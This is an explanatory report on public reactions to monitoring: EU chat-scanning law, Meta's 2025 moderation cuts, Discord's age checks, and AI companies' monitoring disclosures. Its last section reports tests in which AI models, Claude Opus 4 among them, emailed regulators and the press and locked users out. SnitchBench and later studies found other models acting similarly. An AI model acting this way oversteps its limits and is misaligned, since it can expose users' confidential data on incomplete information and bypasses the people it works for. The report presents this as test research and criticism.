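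Opposition to scanning private messages came from a child-protection group as well as from privacy campaigners. The German Society for the Protection of Children backed much of the proposal, including the EU Centre and compulsory scanning of files on platforms' servers, even with classifiers that look for new images, but it rejected detection orders for private messages. It argued that children also need confidential communication and that scanning would lead to more prosecutions of teenagers who send each other sexual pictures of themselves. It also objected that an order would punish customers for a company's failure to reduce the risk on its service. They would lose their privacy, much as if the state monitored all of a bank's customers' accounts because the bank had neglected its money-laundering checks.

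### How the proposal became "Chat Control"

By 2021, Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, was using the name "Chat Control" (*Chatkontrolle*) to attack the temporary exception, as the Commission had not yet proposed anything compulsory. The name is short and, unlike "CSA Regulation", makes clear to readers that the law concerns their own messages.

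Within a year of the proposal, German institutions were using the name "chat control". In March 2023 a committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, held a hearing "on the subject of 'chat control'", and its written questions to witnesses used both names. The German Society for the Protection of Children, which does not object to most of the regulation, used "chat control" in its answers to refer to detection orders.

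General news outlets adopted the name "Chat Control" less consistently. A Euronews headline on 23 July 2026, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), did not include it. Four days later, Euronews' *What is the EU's 'Chat Control'?* (2026) used the opponents' name in quotation marks. TechRadar's *Chat Control*, from December 2025, used it without them. Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026), a Swedish campaigner's blog post, kept the English name in a Swedish text. Specialist publications kept the official vocabulary, as in *CSAM Regulation*, from the European criminal law journal eucrim. These examples, which are not a count, show that the nickname became the usual one among campaigners and in much of the technology press, but not that it changed anyone's opinion.

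Supporters tried to bring the subject back to children. Magnus Brunner, the EU's home affairs commissioner, told members of the Parliament in December 2025 that "it's not about Chat Control, it's about protecting our children". The EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the Parliament's largest party group, referred to "blind spots for predators to exploit". Breyer called the same voluntary scanning a "Trojan Horse" for mass surveillance, as Euronews (2025) reported. His point is partly supported by the EU's own law, whose preamble describes voluntary scanning as "an interference with the fundamental rights" of all users and then sets out why a law may allow it.

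Campaigners came to call the temporary exception "Chat Control 1.0" and the permanent regulation "Chat Control 2.0", which blurred the difference between the voluntary scanning that Google and Microsoft had done for years and compulsory scanning of encrypted messages. In 2025 the German government ruled out "suspicionless" chat control. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a letter in which a campaign alliance says the interior ministry nonetheless supports voluntary scanning of everyone's unencrypted messages. The alliance regards this as a broken promise, though the ministry can answer that the promise concerned compulsory scanning.

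### How compulsory scanning lost its majority

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. The Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It accepted compulsory detection only if a court ordered it against people already under suspicion, and it excluded end-to-end encrypted messages.

The Council took two years longer. A proposal passes there with the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Germany has almost a fifth of the population, so it needs only a few allies to block a proposal. Governments chair the Council in six-month turns, and one chair after another tried to assemble a majority. In June 2024, Belgium proposed that users who refused scanning would lose the ability to send pictures and links. Hungary then proposed to search only for known CSAM. Both gave up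 before a formal vote because they knew they would lose. Poland suggested making scanning voluntary but could not get a majority either.

Denmark revived the proposal for compulsory scanning in July 2025 and planned a vote for mid-October. A week before the vote, the German government said it would oppose the proposal, and Denmark cancelled the vote. Opponents credited their campaign, in which large numbers of people had written to politicians and Signal had threatened to leave the EU. The campaign probably helped, since the German announcement came at its height, but the timing alone can't show how much. The objections were also legal and much older. The Council's own lawyers had warned in 2023 that detection orders might violate fundamental rights, and the previous German government had also opposed scanning encrypted messages.

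On 26 November 2025, EU governments agreed to drop compulsory detection and make voluntary detection permanent. Particle.news' *EU Backs Mandate for Child Abuse Online Law, Drops Mandatory Chat Scans* reports that Germany's support was decisive this time, while the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Poland voted against and Italy abstained. Brunner was disappointed and said he preferred the Parliament's version, according to *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* from the news agency Agence Europe.

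| Text | Who decides on scanning | Whose messages | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary exception, 2021 | The company | Every user's | No explicit exclusion |
| Commission's proposal, 2022 | A court or independent authority | Every user's | Included |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | A court | Suspects' | Excluded |
| Governments' position, November 2025 | The company | Every user's | Excluded |
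| Temporary exception, July 2026 | The company | Every user's | Excluded |

Unexpectedly, the Parliament, which had worried more about privacy, wanted a power to compel companies to scan, while the governments wanted to leave the choice to the companies. When an email provider scans voluntarily, its users have no more say than they would under an order, and no judge has approved the scan. The head of the German Bar Association told Reuter's news site that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because providers take part by choice.

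### How the exception lapsed and returned

The exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission asked for two more years. On 11 March the Parliament agreed by 458 votes to 103, with limits on what companies could scan, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation* reported. The governments refused the limits, and the talks failed. On 26 March the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. The exception expired, and companies again lacked a clear legal basis for scanning messages in the EU.

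Supporters of scanning could now point to a second lapse. The EPP Group said this meant "as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse missed every single day". That figure can't be right for Europe, because it comes to about 20 million a year, nearly as many as the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received from the whole world in 2025. The Commission's figure for 2022 works out at about 4,000 a day for the EU, and some of those reports concerned public posts or stored files, which the exception does not govern. Losing even a few thousand reports a day would have been serious, so inflating the number only weakened the argument.

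On 2 July the governments then adopted a formal position, which sent the text back to the Parliament for a second reading. At that stage the Parliament can reject a text only with a majority of all its members, so absences and abstentions help it pass. heise online's *Partial victory with a catch* called the move a legal trick, though EU treaties provide for it. On 9 July the Parliament let the exception through but amended it, most importantly by excluding encrypted messages. Every government except Hungary's approved the amended text on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France called the encryption exclusion "very broad" but said it did not want to delay the return of alerts.

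The resulting regulation is now law and runs until 3 April 2028. Companies may search messages and webmail for known and new CSAM and for grooming. They may not rely on the regulation to scan audio or any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to determine what the conversation is about. A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies must tell users clearly that they scan, offer a way to complain, and delete data on a suspected case within 12 months.

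The regulation should also produce better evidence. Companies must publish their false positives each year, and governments must publish the numbers of reports received by police, children identified and offenders convicted. Similar duties in the 2021 version had disappointing results. A representative of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft pointed out that the Commission's own assessment could not clearly establish whether the scanning was proportionate, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community. Reuter reports that five companies scan under the exception: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers.

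### The negotiations of December 2026

Negotiators for the Parliament, the governments and the Commission have been trying since December 2025 to agree on a permanent law. They failed to settle the rules for private messages at their sixth round in September 2026. The Parliament insists that searches be limited to known material and to particular users, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known material, new material and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes a plan in the same cable to bypass the Parliament's negotiators by approaching party leaders. Ireland, which chairs the Council, denied having contacted the leaders.

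In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But according to a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland has proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning by choice. The change would not force Signal to scan messages, but companies that wanted to scan encrypted chats would no longer face a clear prohibition.

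Both sides have stepped up their campaigns. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against scanning messages without suspicion of a crime. Breyer (2026) publicised it in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* the day before national ambassadors met on 2 December. On the day of the meeting, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a quick agreement (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The next round of negotiations is due on 8 December. If it fails, companies can go on scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary exception until April 2028.

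## Why did social media platforms cut back their moderation?

Apple's plan and the EU's proposal concerned private photos and messages, and opponents called both surveillance. Social media companies also search what people post, but much of it is already public, so people complain more about removals, which they call censorship. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used the same word in January 2025 when it ended fact-checking in the United States and stopped searching for many kinds of rule-breaking.

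### How the two complaints differ

People who complain of censorship object to losing a post or an audience, while those who complain of surveillance object to being watched, even if the company never removes anything. A company could answer complaints of censorship by leaving more posts up while scanning as much as before. To answer complaints of surveillance, it could scan less and still delete every offending post that users report.

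Both complaints are about a company that judges what people say under its own rules and answers to almost nobody for its mistakes. Some people make both at once. *Key to Kindness* (2024) describes a trial of a phone keyboard that warned people when their draft message seemed toxic. One participant found it "a little bit big brothery", and others felt less free to say what they thought.

Moderation systems can help governments silence people and watch them. *Content Moderation as Surveillance* (Bloch-Wehba, 2021) described how European police units report posts that break a platform's own rules, which can get the posts removed without a court order. Investigators also rely on the data that platforms hold.

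In American politics, conservatives have complained most loudly about censorship, but others have complained too. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) is about users who believe that TikTok removes or hides their posts even when they break no rules.

### What Meta changed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the changes in a video on 7 January 2025. The best known was the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. Since December 2016, Meta had paid independent organisations to assess claims flagged by its software, its users or the fact-checkers themselves. It labelled posts that the fact-checkers rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. According to *Community Notes* (2025), Meta was one of the fact-checkers' two largest sources of income in 2024, and about 8% of the organisations depended on it almost entirely.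 Meta replaced the US programme with a system like the one on X, formerly Twitter, in which users write and rate short corrections.

The change to automated searches matters more for misuse monitoring. Meta's filters had looked for any breach of its rules. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, said they would now focus on illegal and "high severity" violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. Meta would also require a higher level of confidence before its filters removed anything. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more real violations, and Zuckerberg admitted that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

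Meta also loosened the rules themselves. An internal document now allows statements such as "immigrants are criminals" and "trans people don't exist", according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*. Meta also resumed recommending political posts, which it had held back for some time. Because Meta made so many changes at once, it is hard to determine the effect of each one.

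Zuckerberg mainly argued that moderation made too many mistakes. Even if Meta wrongly removed only 1% of posts, he said, that would affect millions of people. He also called the fact-checkers politically biased and accused governments and the press of pushing for more and more censorship. The free-speech group FIRE welcomed changes that closely followed its own recommendations. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) at first welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many errors, some of which had silenced LGBTQ people. After reading the new rules on hateful conduct, EFF said it had been wrong to respond to what was "essentially a marketing video".

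### Meta's figures before and after

Facebook acted on about 5.8 million pieces of hateful content in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. Instagram's figure fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. The magazine Information Age reported that an Australian public inquiry into antisemitism heard these numbers in July 2026. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook's spam removals also fell, from 730 million to 366 million within one quarter.

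Meta also made fewer moderation mistakes. In December 2024, it was removing millions of items a day, and one or two in every ten removals may have been errors, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the middle of 2025, Meta had cut its weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A company can make fewer mistakes by judging better or by removing less. The digital-rights group SMEX argued that Meta's improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations, and the later figures support this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the share of wrong removals worldwide at about one in ten, which is at best half the earlier rate. If the American rate improved by a similar amount, much of the 75% fall in mistakes must have come from removing less rather than judging better.

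Meta also stopped making many correct removals. If one in five of the 5.8 million hateful items had been removed by mistake, the other 4.6 million removals would have been correct under the old rules, nearly four times as many as Facebook later removed in total. The loss is large even though the new rules permit some of those posts and errors may be more common for hate speech than for other content.

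It is harder to establish whether users saw more harmful content. Meta estimates prevalence, or how often people come across content that breaks its rules. It reported little change in most categories, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025. It rose again in the second quarter, which Meta attributed to its own efforts to reduce mistakes, an admission it had little reason to invent. The figure fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, after changes that Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes as adjustments to proactive detection, the automated search for violations that nobody has reported.

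By the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was back at 0.20–0.21%, about three times the level before the change, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta blamed world events for the latest rise. It had also changed how its reviewers label samples and started using AI to measure prevalence, so figures from different years are not fully comparable.

Meta says the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. But it measures prevalence against its current rules, so it no longer counts posts that the new rules allow. Its figure for bullying covers only cases that reviewers can recognise without much context.

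### What outsiders found

The most detailed outside study is *Safety Off*, published in June 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that wants stricter moderation. Its researchers collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. They sorted the comments with OpenAI's models, checked the results by hand and found them about 79% accurate. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) gives the counts.

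The headlines reported a fourfold rise in threats. But the total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so threats rose less as a share of all comments.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | more than 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

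Threats and hate became roughly 70% more common per comment, while bullying did not become more common. The politicians still received four times as many threats in total, which is the figure that matters for deciding whether they need protection. But much of that increase came from extra comments, many of which may have resulted from Meta's decision to recommend more political posts. A new president also took office two weeks after the change, and the study had no comparison group to show how much abuse would have risen anyway.

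Ynet also reported that many of the comments CCDH highlighted disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, they probably broke even its looser rules, and its systems had missed them. Automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million over the same two periods, while users' reports of harmful content rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, too little to make up the difference.

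Benjamin Good, a Meta policy director, defended the new approach at the Australian inquiry. He called proactive detection "the gold standard" but said it carried a serious risk of removing too much. He also said the old system had stopped some Jewish users from speaking out against antisemitism. He would not say how much of the 79% drop came from relying on user reports. Meta does not record which group a hateful post attacks. Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism* reports that none of the major platforms could tell the inquiry whether antisemitism on its service was rising or falling.

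### Why Meta did it

Political pressure best explains the timing. Zuckerberg called the recent elections "a cultural tipping point" and said he would work with Donald Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship. During the campaign, Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison if he interfered in the election. On the day of the announcement, a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, and Trump answered "probably". Meta also promised to move moderators from California to Texas to reduce suspicions of bias, but the newsletter Platformer noted that the company already had moderators in Texas and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, set the policies. The promise therefore makes most sense as a message to Republicans.

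Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States, which supports the same conclusion. The news agency AFP was still checking facts for it in 26 languages in June 2026, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). In a report to the EU updated that month, Meta (2026) said it was still considering whether to apply the January 2025 changes there. If Meta had simply thought fact-checking was wrong or too expensive, it would have had less reason to limit the change to the United States, though European law also makes it riskier to cut back in Europe.

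Cost is a weak explanation for Meta's decision to end fact-checking. Meta said it had spent about $100 million on the programme over its first several years, and the company made a profit of more than $60 billion in 2024 alone. Cost may better explain the company's shift from human reviewers to AI. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026), members of Congress complained in August 2026 that Meta could now automate up to 90% of its internal privacy and integrity risk assessments. But automation is a separate change and doesn't explain why Meta narrowed filters that were already automatic.

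Public backlash is hard to separate from politics, because politicians who attacked Meta were partly speaking for angry voters. But users had complained about wrongful removals for years while Meta kept expanding its filters. The new factor in late 2024 was the result of the presidential election. Most Americans also still supported moderation. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 65% said technology companies should restrict false information online.

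Zuckerberg's views are the hardest to assess. He controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and defended free expression in a well-known 2019 speech, but he also built the filters he now criticises. The evidence can't show whether he gave in to Trump or took the chance to do what he had long wanted.

The owner's views played a clearer role at X. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, promising freer speech, and soon cut its moderation staff and restored banned accounts. Joe Biden was president, so pressure from the White House cannot explain the change. Musk was also cutting costs throughout the company, which explains some of the job losses but not the restored accounts.

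### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Outside researchers who study moderation have also been accused of censorship. The Stanford Internet Observatory was a research group founded in 2019 under Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. During the 2020 American election, it helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms. The platforms decided how to respond, and labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links the partnership reported.

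Republicans in Congress saw the partnership as a way for the government to censor Americans through a university, since public officials could also send it claims. They subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, the same year the conservative group America First Legal sued the researchers, accusing them of mass surveillance and mass censorship. The researchers had collected public posts in bulk but had no power to delete them. Still, people who distrust the platforms could reasonably want to know who was sending them lists of posts.

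By June 2024, Stamos had left, Stanford had not renewed the contract of the research manager, Renée DiResta, and the partnership had said it would not work on that year's election. Stanford denied dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure, and said the founding grants were running out. Pressure and lack of money probably both contributed, because defending the researchers reportedly cost millions of dollars and a group under subpoena is harder to fund. The observatory's election work ended, but its child safety work continued. House Republicans had attacked its work on elections and COVID-19 vaccine claims, but not on child safety. This suggests that politics influenced what survived, though child safety may also attract donors more easily. There is little sign that the general public played a part.

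Researchers also lost tools for studying the platforms. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and nonprofit researchers but not to most newsrooms. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the company has been expanding access. EU law requires large platforms to give researchers data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so.

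Meta now publishes the share of its removals that were correct, which it did not do before 2025, but it reports twice a year instead of quarterly. Outsiders who want to know how many harmful posts Meta misses have to rely mostly on Meta's own estimates or on small samples like CCDH's.

### Discord's age checks

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, faced a backlash over privacy a year after Meta's change. On 9 February 2026 it announced that it would treat users worldwide as teenagers unless it could establish that they were adults. Its software would estimate most people's ages from their account activity. Anyone it could not identify as an adult would have to scan their face or upload an identity document to see age-restricted content or change certain safety settings. Age checks differ from misuse monitoring because they look for children rather than rule-breakers, but both raise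 the question of how much a company may find out about all its users to protect some of them.

Many users wrongly believed that Discord would demand a face scan or an identity document from everybody. They had better reason to doubt that it could keep such data safe. In 2025, attackers broke into a contractor's system and accessed about 70,000 users' identity documents, selfies and other sensitive information, according to EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026). EFF called laws that require age checks a "censorship and surveillance nightmare". Both "censorship" and "surveillance" are accurate, because adults must either give a company evidence of who they are or lose access to lawful content.

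Users also objected to Persona, a company that had handled some of the age checks in Britain, because of its policies and alleged links to governments. MediaPost's *Discord Clarifies, Postpones Age-Verification Rollout* reported that users had found an archived copy of a notice about the British trial, which Discord had deleted from its site on 15 February. The deletion made Discord look as if it had something to hide.

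On 24 February, Discord postponed the worldwide launch of its age checks to the second half of the year. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, apologised in Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* for explaining the plan badly. He said Discord had dropped Persona because it now required face scans to run entirely on the user's device, and Persona's did not. He set conditions for the launch: more ways to prove one's age, a public list of the companies involved, an explanation of how the automatic estimates work, and regular figures on the checks. Communities that had used age restrictions only to hide spoilers or political arguments would get a separate kind of channel.

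On 22 September 2026, Discord announced that the worldwide launch would begin the next day. It now classes accounts as adult, teenage or unconfirmed, and says that more than 90% of users will not have to confirm their age. The others can use a credit card, let Apple or Google share their age range, or scan their face or a document. The law allows less choice in some places. Britain and Australia already had compulsory checks in February, and Discord has since had to introduce them in Brazil and Texas.

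Public backlash almost certainly caused Discord to delay its age checks. The delay came 15 days after the announcement, Discord attributed it to users' complaints, and governments were pushing for the checks. Cost cannot easily explain the delay, because offering more methods and vetting more suppliers adds work, although the backlash may have worked through the fear of losing paying customers. Vishnevskiy and his colleagues had wanted the checks and still do. Legal pressure then helped to bring the plan back, and *Discord Pushes Age Checks With AI Facial Scans Despite User Resistance* (Killian, 2026) gave legislation as the reason Discord had to go ahead.

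Users objected mostly to face scans and identity documents, and they won better protection for the minority who have to prove their age. Discord kept its original plan to estimate ages automatically, which involves examining nearly everyone's behaviour. The estimate draws on how long an account has existed and which communities its owner has joined, though Discord says it does not look at messages or calls.

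## How did the press and users react when AI companies disclosed monitoring in 2025?

Discord's users objected to a planned change, but two AI companies met similar anger in 2025 after describing a model behavior and a review practice that already existed. In May, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that during tests a new model had tried to report apparent wrongdoing. In August, OpenAI mentioned that its staff review threats of violence made in ChatGPT and may pass them to the police.

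### What Anthropic said about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a 120-page system card, a developer's report on a model and its pre-release tests. In a short passage on "high-agency behavior", Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took drastic steps when testers placed it in invented situations involving serious wrongdoing. In one test, the model was working as an assistant at a fictional drug company when it found evidence of falsified trial results. It emailed American regulators and copied in a news organisation before the simulated user could step in. In other tests, it locked users out of systems.

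The system card said Claude Opus 4 did this somewhat more readily than earlier models, but that it was "not a new behavior". Anthropic had used a classifier to search 414 automated test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts cover all drastic actions, including many that didn't involve the authorities. The conversations were also designed to bring out bad behaviour, so the counts can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

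Anthropic wrote that such reporting was "perhaps appropriate in principle" but could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. It warned customers against giving the model instructions that encourage this.

### How a test result became a "feature"

On the day of the launch, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman summarised the finding on X in a post that VentureBeat reproduced. He wrote that if the model thought "you're doing something egregiously immoral", it would "use command-line tools to contact the press, contact regulators" or try to lock the user out. He did not mention that this had happened only in tests.

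Bowman first reworded the post to say that the model needed unlimited access to tools and a style of instruction that was "unusual but not super exotic". Then he deleted the original, saying that people were pulling it out of context. He added that the behaviour "isn't a new Claude feature and it's not possible in normal usage".

The second explanation was more reassuring than the first, slightly more than was justified. It was accurate for people who only chat with Claude, because the model cannot freely use email or a command line there. But a business that builds an agent, a program in which the model acts on its own, chooses the model's tools and instructions. Anthropic's warning to customers would have been pointless if none of them could have triggered the behaviour.

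VentureBeat called Claude 4's reporting behaviour the "ratting" mode and at first described it as a feature. It later added a correction that Anthropic had not deliberately designed the behaviour, but further down the article still referred to the company's "stated policy and feature". The headline of BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) implied that any reader might be reported. The article quoted the system card's conditions and said that Claude would not suddenly report people to the police, but someone who saw only the headline would have believed the opposite.

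The critics VentureBeat quoted were mostly software developers, and included potential customers and competitors. A co-founder of Nous Research, which makes openly available models, said that AI models often mistake spicy mayonnaise recipes for something dangerous. He asked, "What kind of surveillance state world are we trying to build here?" Ben Hyak, who runs a company that monitors AI products, wrote that he would never give the model access to his computer. Another developer said the episode made him root for OpenAI.

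The mayonnaise complaint was valid. When a company monitors for misuse, a person normally reviews what the software flags before anyone calls the police. In Anthropic's tests, the model made accusations without that review, often with incomplete information. "Surveillance" was a less accurate description, because nobody at Anthropic was watching and the company would not have received the model's report, though that might not matter to a customer whose confidential files ended up with a regulator.

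### Other companies' models did the same

Within days, the developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, a set of tests of how often different models contact the authorities or the press about apparent wrongdoing. Willison (2025) reported the results in *How often do LLMs snitch?*. These are the figures for the scenario that gave models the most encouragement to act.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it contacted the government |
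|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 100% |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | 100% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Google | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | just under 75% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | about 45% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | just over 25% |

Claude Opus 4 did stand out in how often it contacted the press. It did so in 80% of runs, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 24% for Gemini 2 Flash, and most of the other models never did. When Willison tried a version of the test himself, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote only to the fictional company's compliance and legal staff, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote to regulators and two news organisations. He regarded the exercise as play-acting, in which the models mostly did what their instructions encouraged.

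In October 2025, Anthropic published broader tests of models from several companies. Its own Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score for attempted whistleblowing, narrowly ahead of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest. Some models tried to report a company even for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic concluded that current AI systems generally should not attempt whistleblowing, because they see only part of a situation, often misunderstand it and could leak private information. The angry developers had made a similar argument in May.

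The behaviour was rarer in a test from the following summer. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran 13 models 20 times each through a scenario about a misreported safety result. Six models never sent confidential information outside the company without permission, and none of the other seven did so in more than three runs. The scenario differed from those of 2025, so the lower numbers don't prove that the models had improved. Lynch and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, now forbids whistleblowing. Under Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's Constitution, the model should raise concerns or decline to continue instead of taking drastic action on its own.

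Press coverage that summer included more context. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) still opened its report with the alarming claim that Claude had disobeyed Anthropic's chief executive. But it said in the same sentence that this happened in a research scenario, and in the next that the chief executive was fictional.

### OpenAI's paragraph about the police

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, the same week that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued the company. Most of the long post explained how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and where its safeguards had failed. A three-sentence paragraph partway through the list of safeguards dealt with people who threaten others.

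When OpenAI detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can ban accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

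Most of the attention went to the second sentence. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai wrote that OpenAI had "quietly announced" the practice and "buried" it in the post. The paragraph had its own heading, which referred to "human review", but readers had little reason to expect it in a post about helping people in crisis. In Germany, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked OpenAI whether it scanned every chat. Slashdot's headline, *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* (2025), omitted the threshold and could easily suggest that the company was forwarding chats in bulk.

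Despite its headline, Al-Sibai's article quoted only seven people reacting to the news, and one of them partly defended OpenAI. The few dozen comments on Slashdot ranged from outrage to indifference. These reactions are enough to show what people objected to, but only a survey could show how many users agreed.

### The objections to OpenAI's police referrals

Many critics felt OpenAI had betrayed a confidence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to be private like those with a "therapist or a lawyer or a doctor". Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about lawyers who use AI tools for their cases, since criminal defence lawyers often have to write about crimes.

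Several Slashdot commenters replied that these professions don't promise complete secrecy either. They were largely right. Many American states require or allow therapists to warn a person whom a patient has seriously threatened, and lawyers can generally break confidentiality to prevent a death. Altman's comparison therefore allows for a narrow exception for imminent violence. But a therapist knows the patient, can lose their licence and usually hears the threat in person. OpenAI's software checks strangers' conversations for threats, and the company had not said how often the software was wrong.

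Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would prevent swatting, in which someone makes a false report to send armed police to a victim's home. An attacker could pose as the victim and type violent threats into ChatGPT. This would be harder than telephoning the police, because software and then a reviewer would have to take the threats seriously, and OpenAI would have to connect them to the victim. But police might trust a report from OpenAI more than an anonymous call, so the company needs to check who is behind an account before it passes on a name.

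OpenAI's description of its reviewers as "trained on our usage policies" did not inspire confidence. Knowing the company's rules is different from knowing how to tell a real threat from a joke, a novel or a delusion. One Slashdot commenter said he typed outrageous things to see how the model would respond, and called reporting such messages punishment for "thought crime". Others doubted that the police would do better. Al-Sibai noted that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse, and that police had killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. OpenAI later used mental health and behavioural experts, which answers part of this criticism.

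Some critics expected the practice to spread. Charles McGuinness, a software developer, recalled the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that large technology companies had cooperated with government surveillance. He thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was already forwarding "interesting" material. Nothing in OpenAI's post supported that suspicion, though its use of "currently" left open the possibility of reporting self-harm in future.

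Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, wrote in OpenAI's defence that people had blamed the company for what unwell users did, sued it and campaigned against it, and that police referrals were the predictable result. A Slashdot commenter similarly recalled that, a few days earlier, people had demanded that ChatGPT scan conversations for signs of suicide. Someone else replied that a crowd contains people with different opinions.

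That reply is fair, and Cohn's argument has another gap. The parents' lawsuit concerned a suicide, and OpenAI had said that it did not report self-harm. But the company also faced questions about violence against others, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut that news reports had linked to ChatGPT. It would have had trouble defending a policy of telling nobody about credible murder threats it saw.

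### What users could already have known

OpenAI was openly monitoring users before August 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI's privacy policy says that it uses personal data, including prompts, to prevent "fraud, illegal activity, or misuse". The company had also said that it used software and human reviewers. Since February 2024 it had published reports on scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns found by investigating accounts, which required looking at what people typed.

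The August post gave users more specific information about a practice they might have guessed at. It mentioned the police, gave a threshold for involving them and said that suicidal thoughts would not lead to a referral. That exception was good news for people worried about privacy, but it got far less attention than the mention of the police.

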